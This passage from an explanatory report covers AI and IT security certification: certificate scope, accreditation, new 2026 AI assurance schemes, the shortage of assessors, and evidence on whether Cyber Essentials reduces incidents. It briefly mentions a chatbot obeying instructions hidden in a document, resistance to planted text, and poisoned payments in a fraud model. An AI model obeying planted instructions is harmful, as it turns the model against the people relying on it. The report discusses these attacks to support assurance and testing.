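| Company | The supplier's parent company | The hospital's contract is with a subsidiary |
| Controls | Statement of Applicability, version 4 | This separate document lists the controls the supplier uses and its reasons for leaving out others, so the hospital should ask for it |
| Certifier | An audit firm, with the mark of UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service | The hospital can look up the firm in UKAS's CertCheck register |
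| Dates | Issued 14 March 2024, valid for three years | Auditors return every year, so the hospital should ask for the latest result |

The certificate is genuine, but it doesn't cover the service the hospital uses, so it gives the hospital almost no assurance about its patients' data. The supplier could extend the certificate's scope to that service or provide other evidence that the service is secure.

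The UKAS mark means that UKAS has judged the audit firm to be competent, impartial and consistent. This is accreditation, and it is separate from certification, which is the audit firm's judgement of the supplier. Anyone can issue a certificate, so a buyer who doesn't check for accreditation may be relying on a firm that no one has examined.

The buyer should check the version and the list of tests on a product certificate, as on a test report, and should also check the intended use.

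### Schemes on offer in 2026

Companies that want outside approval for an AI system can choose between several new schemes, which demand very different evidence.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has extended STAR, its public register of cloud providers' security, to AI. At the entry level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about its controls. The next level adds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which means an outsider has examined how the company manages AI but has not necessarily tested the product by attacking it.

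The British Standards Institution, which is unrelated to the German security office BSI, examines AI systems more directly. Its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, described by DSIT, assesses algorithms, models and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that it launched three more schemes in October 2026, covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and risk management for AI products. Buyers interested in security have reason to ask whether the performance scheme includes attacks, since a chatbot can answer ordinary questions correctly and still obey instructions hidden in a document.

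Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, lifts and other equipment, will begin regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names the three pilot partners as a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care advice service. mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* describes the three certificates companies can choose from.

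| TÜV certificate | Suitable for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Systems outside the high-risk category | Proof that the system meets basic quality and security requirements |
| AI Risk Coverage | Systems with particular risks in use | Documents and an on-site inspection of how the provider limits those risks |
| AI Assurance | Systems whose behaviour needs testing | The same, plus tests of selected properties, such as resistance to unexpected inputs |

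A customer who sees only "TÜV-certified" would not know whether anyone had tested the system. For the hospital's chatbot, AI Assurance would be the most useful of the three if the selected properties included resistance to planted text. The TÜV organisations use their own criteria, so a pass would not show conformity with EN 304 223, although some of the evidence could be used for both purposes.

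The TÜV organisations cite a survey of 1,009 people in which 55% said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI, and 6% named the manufacturers. They sell such tests themselves, and the survey measured trust, not whether that trust is justified.

### Who is qualified to assess AI?

Assessors need the right skills as well as independence. A firm with 20 years of experience testing website security may never have tried to poison a dataset.

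DSIT found that the UK had 524 companies in AI assurance, the business of measuring and checking whether AI systems can be trusted. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap identifies three problems that affect how much a customer can rely on these companies.

The quality of AI assurance is uneven. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed in September 2025, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them, and DSIT considered their quality difficult to judge. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. UKAS was running a pilot to accredit firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

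Qualified assessors are also scarce. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, standards and the client's industry. Firms reported difficulty finding such people and mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

Assessors also struggle to get information. Clients fear revealing trade secrets, or have never recorded what the assessor asks for. Some instead hand over more than the assessor needs, which creates a new security risk. DSIT points to secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an outsider can run tests without taking away the model or data. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

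DSIT considered certifying the methods that assessors use, but decided the market was not ready. Good practice is still changing, and a certificate could suggest agreement among experts that does not exist. It chose to start with the assessors themselves, aiming for professional certification or registration later. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, the government launched a consortium for this purpose in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, develop a skills framework and map the information that assessors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says the field still has no agreed competency framework and no professional body.

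Until these exist, a buyer has to judge the assessor directly. The hospital could ask for an anonymised report on a similar chatbot, the names of the people who will do the work, and an example of a weakness they found that the client had missed.

### Does certification reduce incidents?

Cyber Essentials, which has run since 2014, is the best place to look for an answer. It requires controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reports 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, about a quarter of them at the audited Plus level.

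There is good evidence that the controls can stop common attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 analysis by Jose Such and colleagues, in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. In a 2019 follow-up with 20 smaller firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies assessed what the controls would do if firms applied them properly, and did not compare attacks on certified and uncertified firms.

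Pye Tait Consulting's own evaluation, which DSIT commissioned, compared survey answers from 606 current or former certificate holders with those from 516 organisations that had never held one. It did not count attacks either, because firms experience them rarely and don't always report them. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attribute partly to overconfidence. The evaluators also could not match similar organisations in the two groups. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their clients, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations contacted by telephone took part.

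NCSC's annual review for 2023 reported 80% fewer insurance claims from certified organisations than from uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC attributes a later figure of 92% to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. The UK government has presented the 92% as proof that the scheme works.

Certified firms could also make fewer claims because careful firms are more likely to certify. If careful firms make one claim per 100 firms each year and careless firms make ten, certified firms would make fewer claims on average even if the certificate itself changed nothing.

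| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 certified firms | 1,900, with 19 claims | 100, with 10 claims | 29 |
| 2,000 uncertified firms | 600, with 6 claims | 1,400, with 140 claims | 146 |

The certified firms make 80% fewer claims, even though certification prevented none. With these claim rates, the difference could never exceed 90%, so selection alone could explain the 92% only if the gap between careful and careless firms were even wider. Pye Tait Consulting's survey suggests that some selection occurs. When asked how far they would have implemented the controls without the scheme, certificate holders gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, though some may have overstated this.

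The free insurance covers only £25,000, and some certificate holders told the evaluators that they already had better cover. If such a firm suffers a serious attack, it may claim on its other policy, and the claim might then be missing from the scheme's figures.

The real effect is therefore probably positive but smaller than 92%. Economists who have corrected for differences between firms find that adopting more security controls makes a breach less likely. This finding supports using the controls, but it does not show how many firms adopt them only because of a certificate.

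If certified firms have fewer incidents because they were careful to begin with, the certificate still helps a customer find a careful supplier. Whether certification itself reduces incidents matters more to a government that wants to make it compulsory. Careless firms would then get certificates too, perhaps with as little effort as possible, and the difference between certified and uncertified firms would shrink.

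Evidence on supply chains is weaker. The government has said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation, only 8% of 315 organisations had noticed such a reduction, while 35% had not and 57% could not tell.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to report on their internal controls, and larger ones must also get an outside auditor's opinion. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, estimated that an adverse assessment under the section that includes these audits was associated with about 8.5% more breaches. Executives' own statements that they had found a "material weakness" had no predictive value. This supports outside review, but the effect is modest. A company with a 10% chance of a breach in a given year would have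 a nearly 11% chance after an adverse assessment. Some auditors may also have judged the controls harshly because they already knew of a breach.

### No comparable study for AI

No study appears to have compared the security of AI systems that comply with a standard and those that don't. EN 304 223 is only a year old, and without a published assessment method it is hard to say which systems comply with it. Evidence is also lacking for much older schemes. *sec-certs* (2023) notes that nobody had a systematic picture of how secure products are when certified under Common Criteria or a similar American scheme, FIPS 140. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (2019) more sharply criticizes the evidence for a popular list of security measures. The list's supporters reported that the US State Department had compared it with 3,085 attacks and found "remarkable alignment", but they published no data that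 others could check.

Researchers could study AI systems faster than ordinary networks because they would not have to wait for criminals to attack. They could have the same adaptive attackers target 50 chatbots that conform to EN 304 223 and 50 that don't, then compare the attack success rates. To avoid selection bias, a government could offer 100 small companies free help with the standard, randomly choose half to receive it first, and test all 100 before the second half begins. Neither experiment would show how often real attackers try or how much harm they do when they succeed.

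### Paperwork or security?

Critics say that such standards reward companies for producing documents. TRUSTIFAI's *Sieben Thesen zum aktuellen AI-Safety-Diskurs* (2026) argues that more oversight does not automatically mean more safety, particularly if it consists mainly of documentation, checklists and formal approvals. TRUSTIFAI sells AI testing, so it benefits from this view, but parts of EN 304 223 support the criticism. The standard requires documentation of a system's design but only recommends independent testing and log analysis. A company with a small budget and a customer who asks only about conformity will write the documents first and may never pay for the tests.

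Companies' motives add to the problem. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% said they first got a Cyber Essentials certificate mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. A company that gets certified to win a contract has little incentive to do more than the assessor checks.

However, filling in forms can uncover weaknesses. One large business told the evaluators that Cyber Essentials had led it to find 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) reports a similar experience among small and medium-sized Danish companies that sell to other businesses. Workshop participants found certificates disproportionately expensive and debated whether they covered all aspects of security. Yet they followed a standard, often without seeking the certificate, because it gave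 them a foundation for their security and helped them in discussions with clients.

For AI systems, some records are also security measures. The fraud-detection company traced the poisoned payments through its download log and its register of models. An attack test would probably have missed them, because the testers would have had to guess the gang's pattern of gift cards and transfers.

The objection is strongest against approvals given without anyone comparing the documents with the system. An assessor who read only the documents would have accepted the fraud company's backups before the restore test revealed the missing threshold. A bank with one day to assess a supplier could therefore use the first hour to read the scope of the supplier's certificates and the rest to test the one claim whose failure would harm the bank most.
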